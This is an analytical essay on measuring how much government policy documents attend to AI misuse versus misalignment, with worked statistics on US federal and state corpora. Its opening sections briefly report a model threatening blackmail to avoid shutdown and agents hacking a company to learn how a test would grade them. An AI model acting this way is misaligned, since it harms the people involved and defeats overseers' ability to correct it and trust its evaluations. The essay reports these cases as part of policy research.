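# Measuring how much policy attention goes to AI misuse and to misalignment

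## The crowding-out claim and what would count as evidence for it

Policy attention is the space, time, money or staff that public bodies give to a subject. To find out which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) governments attend to, researchers have started to count signs of this attention in laws, strategy documents, parliamentary debates and the budgets of government institutes. Much of the argument over these counts concerns two risks, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for instance by building weapons, attacking computers or committing fraud. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with those of its designers or users.

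*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known demonstration of how misuse could work, in which researchers showed that anyone with a system for finding medicines could easily make it generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. In misalignment, the danger comes from the system rather than its user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put a model in a simulated workplace and let it read fictional emails. According to the emails, an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown.

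Government papers often use the term "loss of control" and avoid "misalignment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment makes this outcome more likely but is not the same thing. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that enough safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control, and people can also lose control without any misaligned AI, for example by handing over decisions they no longer understand. Mentions of loss of control are therefore a proxy for mentions of misalignment, though usually a reasonable one.

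### The claim and its opposite

The crowding-out claim is causal. It holds that attention to misalignment is lower than it would have been had attention to misuse not grown.

The first argument for the crowding-out claim is that regulators and safety institutes must divide limited resources among several risks, as Uuk and colleagues observe. They divide them differently. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Misuse also has an advantage when staff are assigned, because governments already have ministries that deal with criminals, terrorists and weapons. The causal path to loss of control is more complicated, and Uuk and colleagues warn that the evidence for it may therefore look less mature even where the danger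 is comparable.

Two documents illustrate what worries people who make the claim. NIST, the US standards agency, devoted an entire guidance document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), to misuse. MIRI, a research institute long concerned with misalignment, welcomed an earlier draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and said that accident and misalignment risks still needed guidance of their own. Peter Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee to explain why the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. His examples of serious risk were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and he mentioned risks "from the models themselves" near the end of the letter.

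The opposite view is that concern about misuse builds institutions that later help address misalignment too. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) illustrates this. It proposes rules of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and works through one misuse case, a model able to coach a novice in making a chemical or biological weapon. The same steps of naming a capability, testing for it, and holding the model back until the safeguards exist can apply to other capabilities. Karnofsky notes that companies' commitments already refer to other risks, including models that complete dangerous tasks autonomously, and that some safeguards, such as strong security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), protect against many threats.

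Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. As AI systems become agents, misuse will consist of telling one to carry out a task on its own, and what follows will look much like misalignment. The technical work overlaps as well. Monitoring users and monitoring AI systems require much the same infrastructure, and finding a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model resembles finding a model that will change its behaviour without an attacker's involvement.

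The main disagreement between the two views is over how far the overlap goes, which surely varies with the kind of work. Securing model weights helps against both thieves and a model that tries to copy itself out. An institute that tests whether a chatbot will explain nerve agents probably learns little about whether the chatbot would deceive its overseers. Uuk and colleagues take a middle position. They say that tests of persuasion and of autonomous replication serve both purposes, but they want regulators to keep the two frameworks separate because the remedies differ.

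Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. That technical trade-off would be easy to confuse with crowding out, but it could exist even if governments had unlimited staff for both risks.

### Level, trend and cause

Participants in this debate tend to conflate three questions: how attention is divided between the two risks now, whether that division is changing, and whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other. The CSIS article, for example, makes a claim about the current division when it describes policymakers as increasingly aware of misuse but less aware of misalignment. That claim could be right even if attention to one risk has never reduced attention to the other. An uneven division also doesn't show that governments have made a mistake, since the two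 risks may not deserve equal attention. Uuk and colleagues, who take loss of control seriously, still warn that overestimating it could divert regulators from more immediate and measurable harms.

Critics have for years made a similar claim against people who worry about misalignment, that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and break it into alleged effects, such as technology executives dominating policy debates. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They find the argument largely unsupported. Some trade-offs may exist, but attention is not always zero-sum, and a large risk can draw interest to related risks. Anyone who accepts that verdict should ask the same three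 questions about the crowding-out claim, and showing that misuse gets more attention answers only the first.

### The ratio and the share

Let *A* be the number of units (documents, say) about misalignment and *U* the number about misuse. Relative attention then has two basic measures, the ratio *U*/*A* and misalignment's share *A*/(*A* + *U*). Suppose that a government's output changes like this between two periods:

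| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse documents (*U*) | 20 | 60 |
| Misalignment documents (*A*) | 10 | 15 |
| Ratio *U*/*A* | 2 | 4 |
| Share *A*/(*A* + *U*) | 33% | 20% |

Misalignment's share of policy attention has fallen from a third to a fifth, while the amount of attention it receives has grown by half. A campaigner could therefore accurately report either a decline or an increase.

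The ratio and the share carry the same information, because the share equals 1/(1 + *U*/*A*), but they behave differently when few documents discuss misalignment. With 20 misuse documents and 2 on misalignment, the ratio is 10, and one more misalignment document lowers it to 6.7. With no misalignment documents, the ratio is undefined and the share is zero. A document that deals with both risks is counted in both totals, so the share is strictly a share of mentions. Neither measure accounts for everything else the government publishes. If the total number of its AI documents rose from 200 to 300, misalignment appeared in 5% of them in both periods, which is a third way to describe the same events.

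These figures can't show whether misuse crowded out misalignment. That would require comparing the 15 misalignment documents with the number there would have been if misuse had stayed at 20, which nobody observed. If that number is 25, misuse crowded out ten documents. If it is 15, misuse crowded out none, and the two subjects grew at different rates for separate reasons, perhaps because models became better at hacking and a different team dealt with it. If it is 12, interest in misuse led to three additional misalignment documents, as the institution-building view predicts. Misalignment's share falls to 20% in all three cases.

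Crowding out can happen even when misalignment's share of documents stays steady. If misalignment documents had tripled to 30 while misuse documents also tripled, misalignment's share would have stayed at 33%. But if there would have been 40 misalignment documents without the misuse boom, crowding out would still have occurred. Estimating how many there would have been without the boom requires a comparison, such as a similar institution where attention to misuse did not jump.

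### How the counting works

Most of the counts come from content analysis, which means sorting texts into categories by written rules and counting how many fall into each. It starts with a corpus, the set of texts to count. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used 684 US federal documents from AGORA, Georgetown University's public archive of AI laws, bills, standards and policies. AGORA typically leaves out general laws that happen to apply to AI. This omission affects the comparison between misuse and misalignment because fraud and computer intrusion were crimes long before chatbots, while misalignment has no comparable body of older law. A corpus of AI documents alone therefore probably understates what governments do about misuse. It also leaves out classified papers.

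The result also depends on the unit of count, which could be a document, a sentence, a minute of speech or a pound of spending. Counted as a document, Kyle's letter scores one for misuse and one for risks from the models themselves, a ratio of 1. Counted by paragraph, misuse comes up in three of the six and risks from the models in one, a ratio of 3. A search of the letter for the word "misalignment" finds nothing, and changes in vocabulary over time make such searches even less reliable. Money is a better sign of commitment than words, but a single grant for testing autonomous replication may belong in both categories.

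Coding rules then define what counts as a mention. Hung and colleagues used a three-point scale: none; minimal, for a mention of no more than a few sentences; and good, for clearly described measures, typically filling a paragraph or more. The text has to address the risk itself, so a description of how an agency governs AI counts as coverage of governance failure only if it explains how the arrangements might fail. The scores are used to calculate breadth, which is the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, which is the share of those documents that reach "good".

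Rules like these are useful when a case is hard to classify. A glossary entry in the first draft of NIST's misuse guidance refers to "evasion of human control or oversight" by models, so a keyword search would file a misuse document under loss of control. Events can be as hard to classify as texts. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test would grade them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment, while security practitioners saw a failure of basic precautions. A policy paper about the incident might call it a cyberattack and never mention the agents' goals. That paper would not count as misuse under the definitions above, because no person set out to do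 harm, but two careful coders could easily disagree.

Studies therefore check agreement between coders, but the simple percentage of documents they agree on is misleading for rare categories. If two people code the same 100 documents and each marks 5 as dealing with misalignment, with only 2 in common, they agree on those 2 and on the 92 that neither marked. Their 94% agreement sounds excellent, but they would average 90.5% if each had picked 5 documents at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, which is poor.

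Raters' strictness matters as well as their consistency. Uuk and colleagues had three raters judge the evidence on whether AI models have situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. They then worked out how stricter or more lenient raters might have scored the same evidence. The verdict ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

Language models now do much of the document coding. The project behind Hung and colleagues' data compared several models with expert reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify the rest. Six documents is a small sample for checking how well a model identifies mentions of misalignment, because only 38 of the 684 federal documents contain any. At that rate, a random six would include none of them about 70% of the time.

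### The MIT risk taxonomy

The categories in that project come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) built it by extracting 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and sorting them into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. They divided the domains into 24 types, three of which matter most here.

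Type 4.3 covers the use of AI for cyberattacks, for developing or using weapons, and for mass harm. It is the gravest part of misuse, but fraud and large-scale disinformation are also misuse and have their own types. (Slattery and colleagues list cyberattacks and weapons as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, and the 2026 studies swap them.) Type 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, is almost exactly the definition of misalignment.

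Type 7.2, AI possessing dangerous capabilities, does not belong wholly to either *A* or *U*. It covers abilities such as deception, weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, and under its definition the resulting harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. An analyst can leave it out or calculate the share twice, counting it on a different side each time. The choice matters because Hung and colleagues found type 7.2 in more federal documents (123) than either 4.3 (112) or 7.1 (38).

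Applying the measures to the repository's own contents gives a first result, though for researchers' lists of risks rather than government papers. Cyberattacks and weapons appear in 57% of the source documents and misalignment in 48%, a ratio of about 1.2. When individual risks are counted instead, cyberattacks and weapons make up 5% of the database and misalignment 7%, which lowers the ratio to 0.7.

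## Counting risks in US federal AI documents

Hung and colleagues studied 684 federal documents, which can be used to calculate the ratio of misuse coverage to misalignment coverage for one government. The reliability of that ratio depends on how the documents were selected for AGORA and how a language model scored them.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), runs the AGORA archive. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) explain how it selects documents in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Staff collect candidates from sources such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register, and one person decides whether each document "directly and substantively" addresses AI. The words "artificial intelligence" needn't appear, so a bill on driverless cars or synthetic media can qualify.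 A bill doesn't qualify if it mentions AI only in its "findings of Congress", the preamble in which legislators explain why they are acting. This rule may exclude a few documents about misalignment, since a concern for which nobody has yet drafted a remedy is likely to appear in a preamble.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive is meant to include every federal law and regulation enacted or proposed since 2020 and every executive order issued since then. It includes other federal agency documents only if they are of major popular or scholarly interest, so it probably lacks routine guidance.

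AGORA's staff also tag documents by hand from a list of 77 themes, but these tags are too coarse to separate misuse from misalignment. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, a review of enacted laws, the safety tag covers both military systems that must operate autonomously without GPS and a review of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with CSET to classify the same documents more finely, scoring them on all 24 risk types in its risk taxonomy.

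### How a language model scored the documents

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project. According to CSET, its pilot involved six documents, five language models and six human reviewers. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on agreement and cost, then used it to classify more than 950 documents. The total had passed 1,000 by the MIT AI Risk Repository's April 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

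For each document, the model scores every risk type from 1 (no coverage) to 3 (good coverage). For example, a bill on powerful AI models would score 1 on type 7.1 if it never mentioned systems pursuing their own goals. It would score 2 if it had only one sentence warning that future systems might resist human control. To score 3, it would need measures against that danger with clear procedures, such as requiring an agency to test models for it and report to Congress. A bill that creates an AI safety office without naming the danger would still score 1, because only text about the risk itself counts.

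This rubric combines length and content in one score, though a document can meet one criterion without the other. Three paragraphs of alarm without a remedy are too long for a 2 but lack the measures required for a 3. A one-sentence ban contains a measure but is too short for a 3. The first problem probably affects misalignment more than misuse, since legislators have fewer ready-made remedies for misalignment.

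*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that the April 2026 update replaced the rubric's five-point scale with the current three-point one and revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident. The small comparison with human reviewers therefore seems to have tested an earlier version of the method.

Hung and colleagues kept a document from the classified archive if federal authorities had proposed it, it applied to US jurisdictions, and its last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They mainly wanted to know which industries the documents neglect, and they compared coverage with the views of 272 surveyed experts. Their appendix has the numbers needed to calculate a ratio of misuse to misalignment, though they don't calculate it themselves.

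### The counts

The table gives the types closest to misuse and misalignment. Depth, as before, is the share of mentioning documents that reach good coverage.

| Risk type | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 39% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38% |
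| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
| 4.3 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |

The gravest kind of misuse (4.3) appears in 112 federal documents and misalignment (7.1) in 38, a ratio of about 2.9. Misalignment's share of the two counts is 25%. Among documents with good coverage, the counts are 48 and 10, which raises the ratio to 4.8 and lowers misalignment's share to 17%. Federal documents are thus less likely to mention misalignment than this kind of misuse, and those that do mention it are less likely to propose anything detailed about it. In the researchers' classifications behind the MIT taxonomy, the ratio was only about 1.2.

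The figure of 4.8 is the less reliable of the two because it is based on ten documents. If three more of the 38 had reached good coverage, the ratio would be 3.7. Hung and colleagues advise caution in interpreting depth of coverage for risks that few documents mention.

Neither risk is a leading subject of federal documents. Misalignment ties for seventeenth among the 24 types with environmental harm and exposure to toxic content, while cyberattacks and weapons rank tenth. The most frequent type, with 332 documents, is 2.2, which covers security vulnerabilities in AI systems. It concerns attacks on AI rather than attacks using AI, so it falls outside misuse as defined here. Including it would bring the ratio of misuse to misalignment documents to at least 8.7 to 1. Lack of robustness, governance failure and competitive dynamics each appear in more than 250 documents, so misuse is not the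 only subject that could have displaced misalignment in federal papers.

### Why the types cannot simply be added

Fraud and disinformation are also misuse. The counts for types 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 sum to 402, but the number of misuse documents may be lower because one document can mention several types. Slattery and colleagues note that the domains of their taxonomy are not mutually exclusive and that some risks span more than one. Overlap is normal in the federal corpus, where the counts for all 24 types sum to 2,628 mentions, an average of nearly four types per document.

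Between 160 and 402 documents mention fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. The number is 160 if every document that mentions cyberattacks or weapons also mentions fraud, and 402 if no document mentions more than one of the three. Since 38 documents mention misalignment, the ratio of misuse to misalignment documents is between 4.2 and 10.6. For good coverage, the ratio is between 6.2 and 16. Both ranges are wide, but even their lower ends are above the ratios for cyberattacks alone and for weapons alone.

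Hung and colleagues publish how risks overlap with industries but not how they overlap with each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* lets readers filter individual documents by several categories at once, so a reader with enough time could replace these ranges with exact figures.

### Dangerous capabilities

The result depends most on how type 7.2 is counted, because it falls partly under misuse and partly under misalignment. Of the capabilities it covers, weapons development and cyber-offence matter mostly because of what a person could do with them, while situational awareness and self-proliferation matter mostly because of what a system might do on its own. Persuasion could fall under either category.

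The next table shows the ratio of misuse (starting from type 4.3) to misalignment (starting from type 7.1) under three treatments of type 7.2. The ranges cover every possible overlap between type 7.2 and the type it joins, from no shared documents to complete overlap. For example, adding type 7.2 to misalignment gives that side between 123 and 161 documents.

| Treatment of type 7.2 | Ratio by mention | Ratio by good coverage |
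|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Counted as misalignment | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Counted as misuse | 3.2 to 6.2 | 4.8 to 8.8 |

Counting dangerous capabilities as misalignment makes the counts for misuse and misalignment nearly equal, with misalignment slightly ahead in number of mentions. Someone who wanted to deny that federal documents favour misuse could therefore use the same data and a category that looks defensible.

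The counts give a reason to resist this. Only 38 documents mention type 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals, so the classifier found nothing about it in at least 85 of the 123 documents on dangerous capabilities. Parity requires counting all of these as documents about misalignment. That may be right for some, such as a bill that covers the risk of models copying themselves but doesn't discuss why they would, but it is wrong for a bill that requires testing whether models help with nerve agents. The ratio near 1 looks more like the result of counting misalignment as generously as possible than like a rival estimate.

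Type 5.2 is closer to loss of control in the broad sense than to misalignment, because it covers people who hand decisions to an AI system and lose confidence or skill as a result. But its definition also includes AI decisions that diminish human control, so it could arguably be added to the misalignment side. This would lower the ratio to between 1.1 and 1.8 by mention and between 1.8 and 3.0 by good coverage.

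### Two definitions in the wrong place

Readers who want to reuse the counts should know that Hung and colleagues' appendix mistakenly swaps the definitions for two labels, fraud (4.2) and cyberattacks and weapons (4.3).

The labels match the current taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines 4.2 as using AI to gain a personal advantage over others, which is the fraud definition. In the original 2024 taxonomy, the numbers of the two types were swapped, so most likely somebody renumbered the labels without moving the definitions.

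The counts are unaffected if the slip is only in the printed table. But if the classifier worked from the same mismatched text, some of the 160 documents under fraud may really be about weapons and hacking. There is slight reason to suspect this, because only 20% of the documents under fraud mention finance and insurance. That seems low, although the type also covers plagiarism and humiliating sexual images. If the classifier did use the mismatched text, swapping the two counts completely to correct for it would raise the ratio of cyberattacks and weapons to misalignment from 2.9 to 4.2 when counting mentions, and from 4.8 to 6.2 when counting good coverage.

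### Bills, clauses and executive orders

Hung and colleagues count each document once, and they acknowledge that a narrow document therefore adds as much to their totals as a major executive action. A bill that one member of Congress introduced and nobody debated likewise counts as much as a law in force. They also acknowledge that because the corpus includes both enacted and proposed documents, it mainly measures what documents discuss.

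AGORA's staff add to the problem by dividing large laws with scattered passages on AI into separate documents, each usually a section or subsection. The main case is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set defence policy and authorise spending. The first part of the Emerging Technology Observatory's review counted 147 AGORA documents from laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from the defence acts and 36 came from 19 other laws. One of the 111 requires a pilot programme to improve the logistics of aerial refuelling.

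The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains 37 AI-related sections, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. One of them, which sets up a "Post data pilot program", has its own AGORA entry. A single act can thus add almost as many documents to the corpus as the total that mention misalignment. An executive order that dealt at length with both misuse and misalignment would add one document to each count.

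This splitting probably inflates the count for misuse. Defence acts deal with weapons and computer networks, and the Observatory's examples include threat assessments of drone swarms and cyber operations. Five such sections in one act count as five documents, while a separate bill on misalignment counts as one. Splitting also adds many sections about procurement and training to the total of 684, which lowers the percentage for every risk without changing the ratios between risks.

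The definition of type 4.3 includes using AI to develop new weapons, such as lethal autonomous weapons, without specifying whose. A section that restrains the Pentagon's own autonomous weapons could therefore count towards the 112, although few people would describe a government's authorised weapons programme as misuse. Anyone measuring how much attention criminals and terrorists receive would have to exclude defence documents of this kind.

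By contrast, AGORA's omission of older general laws makes the ratio too low as a measure of everything the federal government does about the two risks. The omission matters less for measuring new attention since 2020, because the archive does include new rules that apply old law to AI, such as guidance on how a fraud statute applies to cloned voices. New attention is also closer to what the crowding-out claim is about. State law and the work of state committees are missing altogether, though other researchers have scored the committees' reports by hand.

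### Errors by the classifier

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the classifier tends to find coverage of a risk where a document only uses governance language, and says the scores indicate broad patterns rather than precise measurements. An earlier version of its *AI Governance Map* said that the classifier's understanding of "governance failure" was not accurate enough to support the finding that documents often cover this type of risk. Governance failure still has the second-highest count in Hung and colleagues' data.

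Even a low, uniform rate of over-attribution inflates rare categories proportionally more than common ones, which makes attention to misuse and misalignment look more equal than it is. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports a mention in 3% of the documents that lack one, and never misses a real mention. Then about 20 of the 38 misalignment documents would be false alarms, leaving 18. The same error rate would remove about 18 of the 112 documents on cyberattacks and weapons, leaving 94. The corrected ratio would be 5.2 instead of 2.9.

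The errors may not be evenly spread. The defence acts are full of security vocabulary, which could cause false positives, particularly for cyberattacks. The classifier could also miss passages about misalignment, because legislators seldom use the term. A language model should handle this better than keyword counting does, because it can take a passage's meaning into account, but nobody has published its error rate for type 7.1. If it missed a third of the documents that mention misalignment, the true number would be 57 and the ratio about 2.0. Missed documents alone would bring the ratio down to 1 only if the model missed two in every three, which is hard to believe because it was chosen for its performance on this task.

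Human coders are also imperfect. Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of staff apply AGORA's 77 tags to the same 21 documents. Agreement corrected for chance was good overall, at 0.83, but ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual tags. The MIT project has so far published nothing comparable for its risk scores. According to its page on the data snapshot of 23 March 2026, a systematic validation is still under way, and staff use spot-checks to find mistakes in the meantime. For the present question, a modest but useful check would be for two people to read all 38 misalignment documents, plus a random sample of the other 646 to look for missed ones.

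Three of these problems would make 2.9 an underestimate of the imbalance: false alarms spread evenly across documents, the omission of older law, and a deeper mix-up of the two definitions. Three others would make it an overestimate: the splitting of defence acts, the breadth of the weapons category, and missed mentions of misalignment. The size of each effect is unknown. It seems safe to accept that federal documents mention cyberattacks and weapons more often than AI pursuing its own goals, but the second digit of the ratio is not reliable.

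### Legal status and year

Hung and colleagues don't break down their risk counts by legal status, but the project's dashboard can. One of its ready-made charts splits the documents with good coverage of each risk by legislative status, and others split them by issuing authority or jurisdiction. The counts for bills and laws could differ considerably. Across the whole archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified most documents as "hard law", meaning text that creates binding obligations, but only 43% of these are enacted. Another 46% are defunct, and the rest are proposals.

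The Observatory's figures for the federal corpus include 147 documents from laws enacted up to March 2025 and 37 from the latest defence act, a total of 184, equal to about 27% of 684. Since most of these come from defence acts, a rough guess is that misuse leads misalignment by more among enacted laws than among bills, where any member of Congress can raise a more speculative worry. This could be checked with the dashboard's data, but not with the published totals.

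A breakdown by year would be more valuable, because the crowding-out claim is about change over time. Hung and colleagues give one total for six years, and none of the dashboard's ready-made charts is by year. Based on their figures, the ratio could have risen from 1 to 5 over the period or fallen from 5 to 1.

A researcher could produce an annual count by matching the MIT scores to the dates in AGORA, which records when each document was proposed and when it reached its current status. The count should use the date of proposal. A bill proposed in 2023 that lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 has 2025 as the date of its latest status, so counting by that date would put its concerns in the wrong year and produce a false surge whenever a Congress ends. With only 38 misalignment documents over six years, the average would be about six a year, and two or three bills could look like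 a trend.

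## Hand-scored reports and frameworks

If a corpus is small enough, people can read all of it without using a language model. Two studies from 2026 did this and reached opposite results. One found no mention of misalignment in the reports of US state committees on AI. The other scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies, and found that alignment was the best-covered group of risks, ahead of security.

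### Eighteen state committees

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the concerns of state policymakers with those of researchers. They ran up to 64 search queries for each of the 50 states and found 31 with an AI committee, 18 of which had published a report. The reports are between 5 and 100 pages long and mostly date from 2023 to 2025. Their subjects vary. Wisconsin's task force dealt with the workforce, and South Dakota's committee also looked at minors' access to the internet.

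Migineishvili and colleagues drew up their codes from seven of the reports, each read by two or three researchers, and one author then applied the codes to all 18. They counted only explicit statements of a risk, challenge or concern, such as a warning that personal data might leak, but not "Data privacy is important". One researcher matched each statement to one or more types in the MIT risk taxonomy, consulting colleagues where necessary. A passing mention counted as much as a long discussion, so the results measure breadth of coverage, not depth. They give no figure for agreement between coders.

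They then compared the share of state reports that mention each risk type with the share of the taxonomy's research sources that mention it. The table converts their percentages for the reports into counts.

| Risk type | State reports (of 18) | Research sources |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 11 | 63% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 9 | 51% |
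| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 8 | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 | 57% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 2 | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0 | 48% |

The 3 in the table needs explaining, because the text of the paper puts the share of reports that mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm at 13%. No whole number of reports gives that figure: 2 out of 18 is 11%, and 3 is 17%. The paper's own table has 16%, which fits 3 reports with the decimals cut off. (It also shows 5 out of 18, or 27.8%, as 27%.)

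Migineishvili and colleagues used a chi-squared test to find out whether the committees and the researchers emphasise different risks. The test first calculates how many times each group would have mentioned each risk type if both had spread their mentions over the 24 types in the same proportions. For each type and group, it then squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The sum of these results is the chi-squared statistic.

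The published percentages imply about 660 mentions in total, 109 of them in state reports. About 31 of the 660 are mentions of misalignment. If misalignment made up the same share of mentions in both kinds of source, about 5 of the 31 (31 × 109/660) would be in state reports and about 26 in research sources. The actual numbers are 0 and 31, so misalignment adds 5²/5 + 5²/26, or about 6, to the chi-squared statistic.

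The published total is 40.04. With 23 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of types), chance alone would produce a total of about 23 on average, and 40 or more only 1.5% of the time. Recalculating the total from the percentages gives 40.2 if 3 reports mention cyberattacks and weapons and 41.7 if only 2 do, so 3 is very probably the right number.

The test shows that the two profiles differ, but misalignment is not the main reason. AI systems that work less well for some groups of people contribute the most to the test statistic, almost 12, because 9 state reports mention them when about 3 would be expected. Cyberattacks and weapons contribute only 2.4. The p-value is rough because the test treats all mentions as independent, although each report supplies about six of them.

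To pick out individual types, the team used a lenient cutoff that about four of the 24 would pass by chance alone. Five passed it. The shortfall for misalignment is well past the cutoff, but the shortfall for cyberattacks and weapons is only just past it.

Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since classifying AI risks is what qualified the research sources for the repository. The federal documents are a better benchmark. They mention cyberattacks and weapons at almost exactly the same rate as the state reports. If state committees raised misalignment at the federal rate of 5.6%, there would still be about a 35% chance that none of the 18 reports mentioned it. The absence of mentions is therefore weak evidence that states neglect misalignment more than the federal government does. One overlooked sentence would raise the state figure to the federal one. But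 a committee report is usually much longer than a section of a defence act, so equal percentages probably mean less attention per page in the state reports.

Eleven reports mention something in the taxonomy's domain of malicious actors and misuse, and eleven mention something in its domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations. The mentions in the safety domain are mostly about opaque and unreliable systems, and none are about misalignment, so using the whole domain as a stand-in for misalignment would wrongly suggest that it gets as much attention as misuse.

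These reports are also poor evidence that attention to misuse crowds out attention to misalignment. Hacking and weapons appear in only three of them, so they can hardly have displaced misalignment from the other fifteen. Fraud and disinformation could more plausibly have displaced it, but so could bias, privacy and jobs.

### Twenty-one prominent instruments

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments on 29 types of risk. The instruments include the European Union's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit, and policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Franklin chose them for prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

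An instrument scores 0 on a risk it never mentions and 1 if it only acknowledges the risk, for example in a preamble. It scores 2 if it contains specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices, and 3 if it also backs them with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. The average over all 609 instrument-risk pairs is 0.64. Franklin sorts the 29 risks into eight groups. Alignment and control has the highest average, followed by a group on governance and institutions, and then security and conflict.

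| | Alignment and control | Security and conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 21 instruments | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| EU AI Act | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Franklin publishes the scores with the supporting excerpts and reasoning, and invites readers to dispute them, but reports no second scorer. Alignment's lead of 0.31 points would disappear if Franklin had scored about three in ten of its entries one step too high. That much error would be large but plausible, because the scores depend heavily on whether a sentence counts as a "provision". Alignment's average is also only 1.04, barely above the level of a bare mention.

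According to Franklin, attention goes to risks that the people writing the rules already have tools to handle. AI companies already run safety evaluations and hire people to attack their models, so policies on alignment can draw on existing practice. Advocates of the crowding-out claim apply the same reasoning to government ministries and predict the reverse. Both could be right if companies write about risks they can test for and governments write about risks they can police.

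### Why the results differ

The choice of corpus probably explains most of the disagreement. The state committees had broad assignments. Eleven of the 18 wanted to strengthen the state's economy, ten wanted to improve government services, and fifteen spoke of responsible governance. They wrote about schools, hospitals and hiring, which states run or regulate. Franklin searched for documents relevant to frontier AI, which is nearly the same as searching for documents that discuss the dangers of very capable systems.

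Company policies are an extreme case. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that developers use these policies to set out how they will evaluate their models for severe risks and mitigate them. The policy of NAVER, a South Korean internet company, sorts the harms people worry about into "loss of control" and "misuse", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A corpus of such policies would give nearly equal attention to misuse and misalignment almost by construction.

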